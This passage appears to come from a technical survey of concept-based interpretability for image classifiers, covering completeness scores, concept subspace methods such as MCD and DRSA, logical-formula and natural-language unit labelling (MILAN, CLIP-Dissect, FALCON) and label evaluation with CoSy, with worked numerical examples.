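All the methods so far depend on a list of labelled concepts, so they can miss features for which nobody has collected pictures. Other methods first search for structure in the network's activations, and people then inspect and name what was found. Without labels to match, developers usually judge these methods by *completeness*, which is how much of the network's behaviour remains when only the concepts are kept.

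### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed such a score for a set of concept directions. At every grid position, they measure the activation vector along each direction, set values below a threshold to zero and rescale the resulting list to length 1. A small network g converts these lists back into a full set of activations, from which the remaining layers of the original network compute the class. Training changes g but not the original network. The score is

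η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_network − A_random)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that any g can reach, A_network is the accuracy of the original network, and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

Suppose a network answers "yes" if exactly one of two features is present, and each feature appears in half of the pictures, independently of the other. Knowing whether one feature is present doesn't help predict the answer, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but the two together have a completeness of 1. To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, which is the average amount a concept adds to the score over all orders of adding the concepts. Here each concept receives 0.5.

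The method learns the directions and g together by maximising

log P(correct class) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · similarity

Closeness is the average dot product between a direction and its nearest image patches, and it is higher for directions with consistent examples. Similarity is the average dot product between different directions, so subtracting it discourages duplicates.

In a test with known answers, pictures contained up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches nearest to each learned direction and chose the shape they had in common. Eight students did this for each of the five methods. They identified all five relevant shapes using the directions of Yeh and colleagues. They identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary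 most, and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method that groups similar image segments.

The method also learned 70 directions from photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and removing near-duplicates left 53. One responded to grass and mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues named these concepts themselves and did not repeat the rating study with photographs.

On film reviews, four concept directions reached a completeness of 0.97. The network classifies about 90% of the reviews correctly and guessing gives 50%, so the concepts preserved an accuracy of about 89%. Yeh and colleagues also appended phrases near one of the negative concepts, such as "wasting my time", to reviews. The network's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103, which is good evidence that the concept affects its decisions.

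The score has two weaknesses. First, it compares predictions with the true labels instead of the network's answers, so a network and an explanation that are each right on 90% of the pictures could disagree on 20% of them and still give a completeness of 1. Second, a high score is easier to reach when there are few classes, as is also true of ELUDE's label agreement. With only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the choice ultimately depends on one number, so a single well-chosen direction could be enough for a high score.

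### Why one direction may not be enough

A direction assigns a single number to each activation vector, but some concepts vary in several ways. Suppose red shirts activate only unit 1 and yellow shirts only unit 2. The direction (1, 0) assigns zero to yellow shirts. The direction (0.71, 0.71) responds to both colors but does not distinguish them. The plane spanned by the two units contains the activation vectors for red shirts, yellow shirts and every mixture of the two.

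Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, compared concept subspaces with single PCA directions in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16. For the class "basketball", the subspaces seemed to correspond to shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. PCA needed separate directions for varied things such as colourful shirts, and none of its five directions picked out the ball. PCA did better on golden retrievers, whose pictures vary less, although it used two directions for the nose. The researchers judged these results by eye.

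### Finding the subspaces

Their method starts with activation vectors from random grid positions, in pictures of one class or several. It then writes each vector as a combination of the others,

a_i = Σ_{j≠i} r_ij a_j

with a penalty on the coefficients r_ij that makes most of them zero. The penalty favours vectors from the same subspace, because a point in a plane needs only two others from that plane, and a point on a line through the origin needs only one other from that line.

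Here is an invented example with three units, in which the shirts lie in a plane and the balls on a line.

| Patch | Activation vector | Sparse combination of the others |
|---|---|---|
| red shirt | (2, 0, 0) | orange shirt − 0.5 × yellow shirt |
| yellow shirt | (0, 2, 0) | 2 × orange shirt − 2 × red shirt |
| orange shirt | (2, 1, 0) | red shirt + 0.5 × yellow shirt |
| dim ball | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 × bright ball |
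| bright ball | (0, 2, 2) | 2 × dim ball |

Without the penalty, one could add "orange shirt − red shirt − 0.5 × yellow shirt" to the combination for the dim ball. These three terms cancel out, so the result would still be exact, but it would link the ball to the shirts for no reason.

The next step sets the strength of the link between each pair of vectors to the sum of their absolute coefficients, |r_ij| + |r_ji|. Spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into groups, then uses these links to separate the vectors into clusters. In the example, the shirts link only to shirts and the balls only to balls. The analyst can set the number of clusters or derive it from the pattern of links.

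Finally, PCA finds a basis for each cluster, and a rule of thumb sets how many dimensions to keep. The shirts give the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the balls give the line through (0, 1, 1). Real activations are noisy, so before clustering, the method also discards vectors that the others reproduce poorly. The cut-off is at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the patches would not be used to define any concept.

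### Dividing a class score among subspaces

In the 2022 paper, the researchers used separate attribution methods to estimate how much each concept matters. A year later, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, obtained the contributions directly from the class weight vector. They add one more subspace, the *orthogonal complement*, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts. An activation vector a then splits into one part per subspace, and so does the class score before the bias:

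w·a = w·a₁ + w·a₂ + … + w·aₙ + w·a_⊥

The split is unique if no direction in one subspace can be built from directions in the others. MCD assumes only that no two subspaces share a direction, which is too weak to guarantee a unique split for three or more concepts. For example, three different lines in the same plane meet this condition, but a vector in that plane can be split among them in many ways. This problem is unlikely in a layer with far more units than concept dimensions.

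Suppose the class "basketball" has the weight vector w = (2, 1, 2) and a picture has the activation vector a = (3, 4, 2), which gives a score of 14. Only the ball line has a nonzero third coordinate, so the ball part must be (0, 2, 2), and the shirt part is the remaining (3, 2, 0). The ball contributes 6 points and the shirts 8. Taking the point nearest to a in each subspace separately would count the overlap twice, giving 9 points for the ball and 10 for the shirts.

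MCD measures completeness from the weights alone:

η = 1 − ‖w_⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

where w_⊥ is the part of the class weight vector that lies in the orthogonal complement. If the clustering had found only the shirts, the complement would be the third axis, w_⊥ would be (0, 0, 2), and completeness would be 1 − 4/9 = 56%. The shirts would contribute 10 points and the complement 4. Finding the ball raises completeness to 100% and, as with IBD's overlapping concepts, reduces the shirts' contribution, here from 10 to 8.

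### How many dimensions MCD needs

Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes with ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 trained by a newer procedure. For each class they added concepts until completeness reached 50%, so the result is the number of concepts needed to reach that target. The angles in the table come from the paper's average distances between subspaces, and each total is the product of the two averages before it.

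| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Typical angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 | 68° |
| the same subspaces, made perpendicular | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 | 90° |
| MCD with k-means, which groups nearby vectors | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 202 | 48° |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 | 90° |

Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD. But PCA uses fewer dimensions in total, so MCD's advantage is that it arranges the directions into a few groups. All four results are well above chance, since a random subspace with 212 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would average 10% completeness.

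The first two rows show that completeness doesn't depend on how one divides the space, because making the subspaces perpendicular leaves their combined span the same. But the concepts changed considerably. In the perpendicular version, one concept covered most of the object and the others were barely active.

For the class "beach wagon", the researchers fixed the number of concepts at five and compared three networks. Completeness was 89% for the original ResNet50, 84% for the vision transformer Swin-T, and 49% for ResNet50v2. Across the ten classes, ResNet50v2 had lower completeness with 30 concepts than ResNet50 had with three. The researchers take this to mean that the newer training procedure gives the network a richer set of features.

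Another possible reason is that the newer training procedure leaves more weight on directions along which the activations are close to zero. Such weight contributes little to the score, so, as with the length of IBD's residual, a share of the weight vector need not match a share of the score. Calculating how much the complement contributes to the scores of many pictures would help distinguish the two explanations.

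### Subspaces chosen for their effect on the prediction

MCD clusters activations without checking whether the classifier uses them. PCA also favours directions along which the activations are large or varied, even if later layers ignore those directions. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) search instead for directions that contribute to the class score.

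For a direction u of length 1, they define the relevance as

R = (u·a)(u·c)

where the vector c gives the contribution of each unit to the score per unit of activation. If a linear layer follows directly, c is the class weight vector. For earlier layers, it comes from an attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step.

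Their first method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the directions with the highest average relevance. These are the leading eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ], where E is the average over pictures. In a last layer, where c is the same for every picture, the best single direction lies halfway between the average activation vector and the class weight vector. If these vectors are (5, 0) and (3, 4), the average score is 15. The halfway direction, (0.89, 0.45), has a relevance of 20, and the perpendicular direction has −5. A small subspace can therefore account for more than 100% of the score when the rest of the space contributes negatively.

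Chormai and colleagues test such directions by removing patches of the picture in order of relevance and measuring the area under the curve of the class score. A low area means that the most important patches came first. In a VGG16 with LRP, the area was 5.36 for one PRCA direction, 5.97 for the whole layer, 7.67 for the most relevant single unit and 7.92 for one PCA direction. The PRCA direction did better than the whole layer in two of the six test settings, including this one, and worse in the other four.

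The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several perpendicular subspaces. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some pictures, but also a balance between them, so that no single subspace accounts for all the relevance. In the main test, four subspaces of equal size filled the whole layer, leaving no complement. Each has 128 dimensions in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18. Their contributions add up to the same total as before the division.

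To compare the divisions, Chormai and colleagues made one heatmap per subspace and removed patches according to all the heatmaps at once. This test favors divisions whose subspaces highlight different important places. Lower numbers are better. The Shapley column uses Shapley values instead of LRP.

| Division of the layer | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | ResNet18 on scenes, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
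| none | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.60 |
| random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.23 |
| Network Dissection | 3.36 | 3.30 | – |
| IBD | – | – | 2.57 |
| DRSA with a in place of c | 3.20 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.16 |

DRSA had the best result in every column. But random subspaces were also much better than an undivided layer, so part of the gain comes from dividing the layer into four parts, regardless of what they contain. The comparison with IBD covers only seven scene classes, and the difference of 0.41 is about the size of the column's largest error bar, 0.40. The test also measures only where the evidence is, which puts IBD at a disadvantage because its directions were the only ones in that column that had to match a human concept.

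### Adding up and meaning something

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that researchers have both called completeness. *Model completeness* means the concepts contain enough information to recover the network's outputs. *Attribution completeness* means the concepts' contributions add up to the score.

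One framework describes concept discovery as a pair of functions, an encoder that turns an activation vector into concept values and a decoder that turns them back. If the decoder restores every vector exactly, the concepts have model completeness. If the decoder and the rest of the network are also linear, apart from constant terms, the concepts' contributions add up exactly. MCD meets both conditions when its orthogonal complement is included, so its exact sum is a special case.

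Most methods reconstruct the activations only approximately. For a linear last layer, Kůr and colleagues prove that the typical error in the class score is at most the length of the weight vector times the typical reconstruction error. In a ResNet50, the error just before the last layer was about a quarter of this limit, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the classifier. The framework also covers HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues' 2025 successor to MCD, and the subspace-aware sparse autoencoders of Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), which give each concept a block of several numbers.

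None of these guarantees involves the meaning of the concepts, which Kůr and colleagues say needs separate evaluation. In the worked example, one can replace the ball line with any other line outside the shirt plane, and the contributions will still add up to 14:

| Line | Contribution of the plane | Contribution of the line |
|---|---|---|
| through (0, 1, 1), the balls | 8 | 6 |
| through (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 4 |
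| through (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 10 |

Completeness is 100% in all three cases. Evidence that a part is meaningful must come from a test that an arbitrary division would probably fail.

In a 2022 study, Vielhaben and colleagues searched for concepts in each of four ImageNet vehicle classes and in all four together. The subspaces they tagged as wheels were close to one another, and a wheel subspace from one class also highlighted wheels in pictures of the others. Arbitrary subspaces would be unlikely to match in this way, although the researchers assigned the tags themselves.

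Both papers by Vielhaben and colleagues also test whether the concepts highlight important regions. They remove the regions one concept at a time, starting with the most relevant, and fill the gaps from the surroundings. In the 2023 test, accuracy fell faster per removed pixel with MCD's sparse subspace clustering than with k-means or ACE. With PCA and the perpendicular subspaces, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, which usually covered the whole object. A steep fall alone doesn't show that a method separates concepts, since a heatmap of the whole object would also produce one without separating a dog's head from its fur. The 2022 paper adds that the results may depend on the filling method, and that predictions for heavily altered pictures may be unreliable.

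Chormai and colleagues have stronger evidence for one of their subspaces. Their VGG16 relied partly on Chinese watermarks to recognise cartons, and one of the four DRSA subspaces for that class highlighted the watermark. They added watermarks to 25% of the pictures of similar classes, such as envelopes and crates, which reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. They then subtracted the watermark subspace's above-average relevance from the carton score, which restored 3.6 percentage points, more than doing the same with any other subspace. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures restored 4.8 points, but this requires knowing about the watermark and producing examples of it.

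None of the subspace studies asked outside raters to name the parts. The beach wagon comparison shows why such raters are needed. Vielhaben and colleagues describe the concepts of the original ResNet50 as narrower than those of ResNet50v2 in one passage and as broader in another.

### More completeness makes naming harder

Adding a dimension to a subspace can only shrink the orthogonal complement, so MCD's completeness never falls, and one can always reach a target by adding more dimensions. But each new dimension gives two patches in the same concept another way to differ. The k-means version of MCD needed the fewest concepts, with 75 dimensions each, and its developers found these concepts very broad and hard to tell apart. Yeh and colleagues face a similar choice when they set λ₁ and λ₂, since larger values favour consistent examples over completeness. They recommend the largest values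 that keep completeness high, usually above 0.95.

High completeness with few dimensions doesn't guarantee a useful name either. The class weight vector is a single direction with 100% completeness, but its only obvious name is that of the class.

Large subspaces also make the usual way of naming them less reliable. MCD illustrates a concept with the patches that have the longest activation vectors in its subspace. But a patch's contribution to a class score depends only on its activation along one direction, given by the part of the class's weight vector that lies in the subspace. In the worked example, this part is (2, 1, 0) for the shirts. The red shirt (2, 0, 0) and the yellow shirt (0, 2, 0) are equally strong examples of the concept, but the red shirt contributes 4 points and the yellow one only 2. With 44 dimensions, the differences can be much larger. In tests by Vielhaben and colleagues,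 the maps of activation and of positive contribution had an average correlation of only 0.45.

Comparing MCD's 50% or 89% with a figure for IBD is therefore misleading. MCD's score is a share of the weight vector's squared length, and IBD's mean residual of 65.9% may not be. Even on a shared scale, the comparison would be uneven, because MCD needed about 212 dimensions to reach 50%, whereas IBD listed seven concepts in its topiary example. Yeh and colleagues' score measures accuracy and ELUDE's measures label agreement, so neither is on MCD's scale.

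The larger difference is that IBD learns its directions from labelled pictures before it is applied to a class, while MCD takes its subspaces from the network's activations on the class's own pictures. Yeh and colleagues adjust their directions to raise the score itself. A high score from a method without labels therefore does not show whether human concepts could have scored as high.

Labels also make it possible to test whether a concept's name is right. Researchers can check whether a "bed" direction finds beds in new labelled pictures, but a subspace that someone named "windows" after looking at its best examples has not been tested this way. A fair comparison of the two approaches would use the same network, classes and number of dimensions, and would check the names from both on new pictures.

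## Unit labels beyond a fixed list of concepts, 2020 to 2026

Subspace methods leave the naming to people, but other researchers kept Network Dissection's goal of labeling each unit automatically and tried to widen the choice of labels. They first combined Broden's concepts into logical formulas. From 2022, they used a second neural network to supply the words, which removed the need for pixel labels but made the unit labels harder to verify.

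### Logical formulas

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) labels units with formulas that join concepts using AND, OR and NOT. As in Network Dissection, a unit's mask marks the top 0.5% of its activations. The mask for "water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue pixels. The unit's label is the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask.

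With 1,105 concepts, there are more than a billion three-concept formulas, so Mu and Andreas used *beam search*. It starts with the best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen length.

The following table uses one of their formulas, with invented pixel counts for a unit that fires on 500 pixels.

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
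|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2,000 | 260 | 0.116 |
| river | 1,000 | 140 | 0.103 |
| water OR river | 3,000 | 400 | 0.129 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1,200 | 380 | 0.288 |

Excluding blue removes 1,800 pixels from the formula's mask but only 20 from the overlap.

A concept can enter a formula even if it matches the unit poorly. Adding "river" to "water" raises the IoU, although only 14% of the river pixels activate the unit. A new OR term that doesn't overlap with the existing formula raises the IoU whenever the ratio of its pixels inside the unit's mask to those outside is higher than the current IoU. If the formula's IoU is 0.06, such a term raises it when 6% of the new concept's pixels activate the unit.

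Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Allowing more concepts cannot lower the IoU, because the search can always keep the shorter formula, so some of the added terms may only fit chance features of the probe pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on different pictures from those used to find it.

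The paper lists the first 40 units without selecting them. Here are five of these, with IoU in brackets:

| Unit | Best single concept | Best formula with up to three concepts | IoU with up to ten | What Mu and Andreas saw in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | 0.133 | fields of plants |
| 14 | boxing ring (0.038) | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers (0.061) | 0.081 | fences, horizontal lines |
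| 16 | indoor ice rink (0.031) | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym (0.064) | 0.112 | gyms, windmills, other things |
| 21 | bookcase (0.063) | bookcase OR fire station OR book (0.098) | 0.116 | bookcases, fire stations |
| 24 | fireplace (0.053) | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit (0.058) | 0.060 | beds, fireplaces, other things |

For unit 7, the single label was too narrow, and a formula with three concepts more than doubles the IoU. For unit 24, even ten concepts barely raise the IoU, so the formula gives little information about what the unit responds to.

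Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination, while the rest fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words are related in meaning, and 10 detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 28 responded to things that only look alike. One, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seemed to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Deciding whether concepts look alike or are unrelated takes judgement. They counted unit 21 as responding to unrelated things, but its longer formula includes "garage door", and shelves and garage doors both consist of regular panels.

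The formulas also helped the researchers construct pictures that the network misclassifies. They looked for units that had a large weight for a class but a formula that seemed irrelevant to it. One unit with a large weight for "clean room" also detected ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". The same edit did not work on other networks. Another unit, which detected water that isn't blue, counted towards "swimming hole", and turning the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in several networks.

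These experiments use a unit's label to predict its effect, which the earlier ablation of the most important units for a class did not do. But Mu and Andreas picked the examples by hand, and pasting an igloo into a picture changes many units at once, so the error may come from a different unit than the one they meant to test.

The network was more accurate on pictures that activated units with a high IoU (r = 0.31). In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was lower when high-IoU units were active (r = −0.60). Formulas fitted best in that model when a unit had learned a shortcut, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, so a unit that is easy to describe is not necessarily useful.

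Later work improves the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) looks for a separate formula in each of several activation ranges, so it also describes the moderate responses that Network Dissection ignores. It saves time by estimating a candidate formula's IoU before computing it, and still finds the best formula inside the beam, though the best formula overall may lie outside it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) splits the IoU into parts so that the search can rule out whole groups of formulas and still be certain to find the best one. This removes search errors, but the formulas still contain only annotated concepts.

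### Descriptions in ordinary language

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that trains a network to write a phrase describing each unit. MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with only the active regions visible. For each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, three Mechanical Turk workers described what these regions had in common, which gave 60,000 descriptions for training.

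A captioning network trained on these descriptions estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions E with the phrase d. A language model estimates p(d), the probability of the phrase for any unit. MILAN takes 50 likely phrases and chooses the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where λ is 0.2. The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals. "Animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.05 for any unit, so it scores −1.01. "Grass near animals" is less likely for these regions, at 0.15, but much rarer in general, at 0.001, and scores −0.52. MILAN would choose the longer phrase.

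Hernandez and colleagues compared methods using BERTScore, which is higher when the words of two texts have similar meanings according to a language model. The table gives each method's score against human descriptions, for networks absent from MILAN's training data.

| Network | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning without the second term | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
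| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to the formulas' complexity and to a smaller vocabulary, since their version of Network Dissection took its labels from several segmentation networks. The measure may also understate the formulas' accuracy, because a phrase full of ORs and NOTs looks unlike a person's description even if it covers exactly the right pixels. MILAN has an advantage on this measure because it learned from descriptions by the same kind of workers who wrote the reference descriptions.

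Newer captioning models score slightly higher than MILAN. *DeViL* (2023) reports average BERTScores of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for the captioning model ClipCap and 0.382 for its own method, all trained on the same descriptions.

MILAN also makes mistakes that a person would notice. It labeled one unit "noodle dishes", although the unit responds to yellow and green animals, food and instruments. It labeled another "athletes", which describes what surrounded the active regions, while people described the unit as "the crowd", which was in them.

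Hernandez and colleagues regard BERTScore as a sanity check and consider practical use the better test. They trained a ResNet18 on pictures from ten classes, with the class name printed in a corner of half the pictures. On test pictures with a random class name in the corner, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. Of the 1,024 units they examined, 300 had MILAN descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". They removed these units one at a time, starting with those that mattered least on ordinary pictures, and accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by 4.9 percentage points after 13 units. When they chose the stopping point without looking at the misleading pictures, the gain was 3.1 points. Removing units in the same order but regardless of their description gave less than 1 point, so the descriptions identified units that caused the errors.

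"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" compares networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures with networks trained on a version in which all faces are blurred. Its labeling method, MILAN, found 213 face units in the first group and 142 in the second. Some of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, so blurring did not stop the networks from learning such features.

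### Words from an image-text model

MILAN has to be trained on human descriptions of units. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into vectors. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors, so it can measure how well any picture matches any word.

CLIP-Dissect needs a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common words in English. It records each unit's activation on every picture, averaged over the grid, and looks for the word that best matches the pictures with high activations. The score of word t is

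Σ log(1 + m(x)(p(t | x) − 1)) − log p(t)

Here p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word t for picture x when choosing from the list. The weight m(x) falls from 0.998 for the unit's strongest picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 after that. As in MILAN, the last term penalises words that would fit any unit in the layer.

If the word doesn't match the strongest picture at all, that picture contributes log 0.002 = −6.2. Without the weights, it would contribute log p(t | x), which has no lower limit, so one odd picture could rule out the right word. On the final layer of an ImageNet network, with a list of only the 1,000 class names, the weighted score gave the right name for 95.0% of the units, compared with 15.9% for plain cosine similarity.

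Oikarinen and Weng used final layers because each unit there has a known correct label, the name of its class. In a ResNet18 trained on scenes, 267 of the 365 class names are also Broden concepts. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 155 of these 267 units (58.05%), and Network Dissection to 117 (43.82%). Both methods used Broden's images and words, but only Network Dissection had the annotations.

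Training pushes the final units towards their class names, so they are probably easier to label than hidden units. For hidden layers, Oikarinen and Weng asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how well the labels described the ten pictures that activated each unit most strongly. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random words. They fitted less well further down the ranking, where pictures sampled from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label, even for the most interpretable units.

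The methods also differ in what people have to provide and in how long they take. Oikarinen and Weng measured the times for labelling five layers of a ResNet50 on the same hardware.

| Method | Material for the labels | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | pictures with concept labels, mostly pixel by pixel | well over 14 hours |
| Network Dissection | the same | over 4 hours |
| MILAN | 60,000 descriptions of units | 56 minutes |
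| CLIP-Dissect | a word list and a trained CLIP model | 4 minutes |

CLIP-Dissect loses information about position because it averages each unit's activation map before comparing it with words. It labelled one early unit "zebra" although the unit probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" where "blue" would be closer. It also missed a unit for white backgrounds. Network Dissection can separate an object from its surroundings because it checks where in the picture the unit fires.

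### FALCON and its "subspaces"

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, recover some of the position information by cropping. Their method, FALCON, uses Grad-CAM to cut out the part of each picture that activates a unit. It then uses CLIP to search LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web, for the five captions that best match each crop. It scores each word by the average similarity of the captions that contain it.

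FALCON then finds images that activate all the other units much as the unit's strongest images do, but barely activate this one, and discards any word that also describes them. For one unit, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "corded" and "komondor", a breed with a corded white coat. This step addresses overly broad labels, which are common when a method uses only strong activations. In examples, FALCON's words were more specific than MILAN's. Mechanical Turk participants judged which of the top five words were relevant, and by their judgments FALCON had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84.

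The subspaces in the FALCON paper's title are groups of two or more units, not new directions like those of Vielhaben and colleagues. FALCON labels the pictures that strongly activate every unit in a group, much like joining the units with AND. Kalibhat and colleagues grouped units because fewer than 20% of them could be explained individually. About 20% of units activated strongly on more than ten pictures, and some of these still had no recognisable theme. One unit in a self-supervised ResNet50 responded to both mushrooms and water towers.

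Pairs of units gave much more uniform sets of pictures than single units did, with labels such as "anemone, sea, fish". This is partly expected, because requiring a second unit to be active removes pictures from the set. A layer of 2,048 units also has about two million pairs, so some will look coherent by chance. The result would be more convincing for pairs that keep their theme on new pictures.

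### Testing labels with generated pictures

When a label can be any phrase, there may be no annotated pictures to test it on. *CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024) uses a text-to-image model to create pictures of the proposed concept and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more.

CoSy has two scores. The first, AUC, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph. The second is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs. These scores can reveal a label that is plainly wrong, but not one that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it strongly, so "poodle" can score as high as "dog".

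Two tests by Oikarinen and colleagues show how widespread this problem is. Each test, either deleting correct labels or adding wrong ones, should lower a measure's score, and the first two columns of figures give the share of units for which it did. The last column shows how well a measure scores correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known functions, such as those in final layers. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives about 0.

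| Measure | Labels deleted | Labels added | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of the unit's strongest pictures that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| share of the concept's pictures that activate the unit strongly | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| difference between mean activations | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| correlation, with half the pictures taken from the strongest | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
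| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| correlation over all pictures | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

The first row is the usual test with human raters. Some studies of language models reduce labelling by taking half their examples from those that activate a unit most strongly. Doing this with pictures makes correlation, an otherwise good measure, perform worse, close to the level of the usual test.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 10 pictures out of 10,000 that show dogs, and half of these dogs are poodles. For the label "poodle", the five poodle pictures activate the unit more than 9,990 of the other 9,995 pictures and tie with the five that show other dogs. The AUC is therefore 0.99975, almost the same as the 1 for "dog", while IoU falls from 1 for "dog" to 0.5 for "poodle". If half of all pictures showed dogs, and half of those dogs were poodles,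 the AUC for "poodle" would fall to 0.83, so AUC works for common concepts but not for rare ones.

Correlation did best on known units, probably because it uses the whole range of activations, whereas IoU reduces them to yes or no at a threshold. Computing correlation also requires knowing whether each picture contains the concept. Generating pictures of poodles doesn't provide this information for the photographs, some of which may also contain poodles. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on generated pictures alone. If a unit labelled "poodle" also responds to other dogs, adding generated pictures of those dogs would show that the label is too narrow, but someone would first have to suspect that it is.

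More recent methods use generated pictures to find labels as well as to test them. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise a unit's label over several rounds and, like CoSy, generates pictures of the proposed concepts. If CoSy is then used to test the labels, a high score could partly reflect something typical of generated pictures instead of the concept, because both the search and the test use them.

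### What a second network adds and hides

A second network can describe features for which nobody has outlined examples, and can label thousands of units in minutes. CLIP-Dissect can name things that are missing from its probe pictures. Using pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Network Dissection could not have done this because a unit's IoU with an absent concept is always zero.

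But in these cases the label comes from CLIP's associations, since the test images didn't include the animal. CLIP labelled a heron unit correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, but it could just as easily have produced a plausible wrong label, and most of the dog and bird units got wrong labels. With Broden, researchers can trace a wrong label to particular pixels that a person outlined. When CLIP labels a stripe detector "zebra", they have to study the unit separately to find out whether the unit or CLIP fails to distinguish stripes from zebras.

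CLIP may also have the same blind spots as the network it describes, for instance if both learned from photographs in which cows always stand on grass. Oikarinen and Weng expect CLIP to do poorly in specialised fields such as astronomy, where people most need help with unfamiliar features. Human labels contain errors too, but those errors don't depend on how a similar network processes the image.

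CLIP-Dissect and MILAN always produce a label, even for a unit with no clear function, while Network Dissection leaves a unit unlabelled if no concept reaches the cut-off. Oikarinen and Weng set a cut-off for CLIP-Dissect by choosing the score above which labels earned an average rating of 0.75 out of 1. By this standard, 69.7% of the units they examined in the scene ResNet18 and 77.8% in the ImageNet ResNet50 were interpretable. These figures are not comparable with the share of units that pass Network Dissection's cut-off, because they are based on ratings of the pictures that most strongly activate each unit, and such ratings cannot detect labels that are too broad.

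## Single units against learned directions, 2023 to 2026

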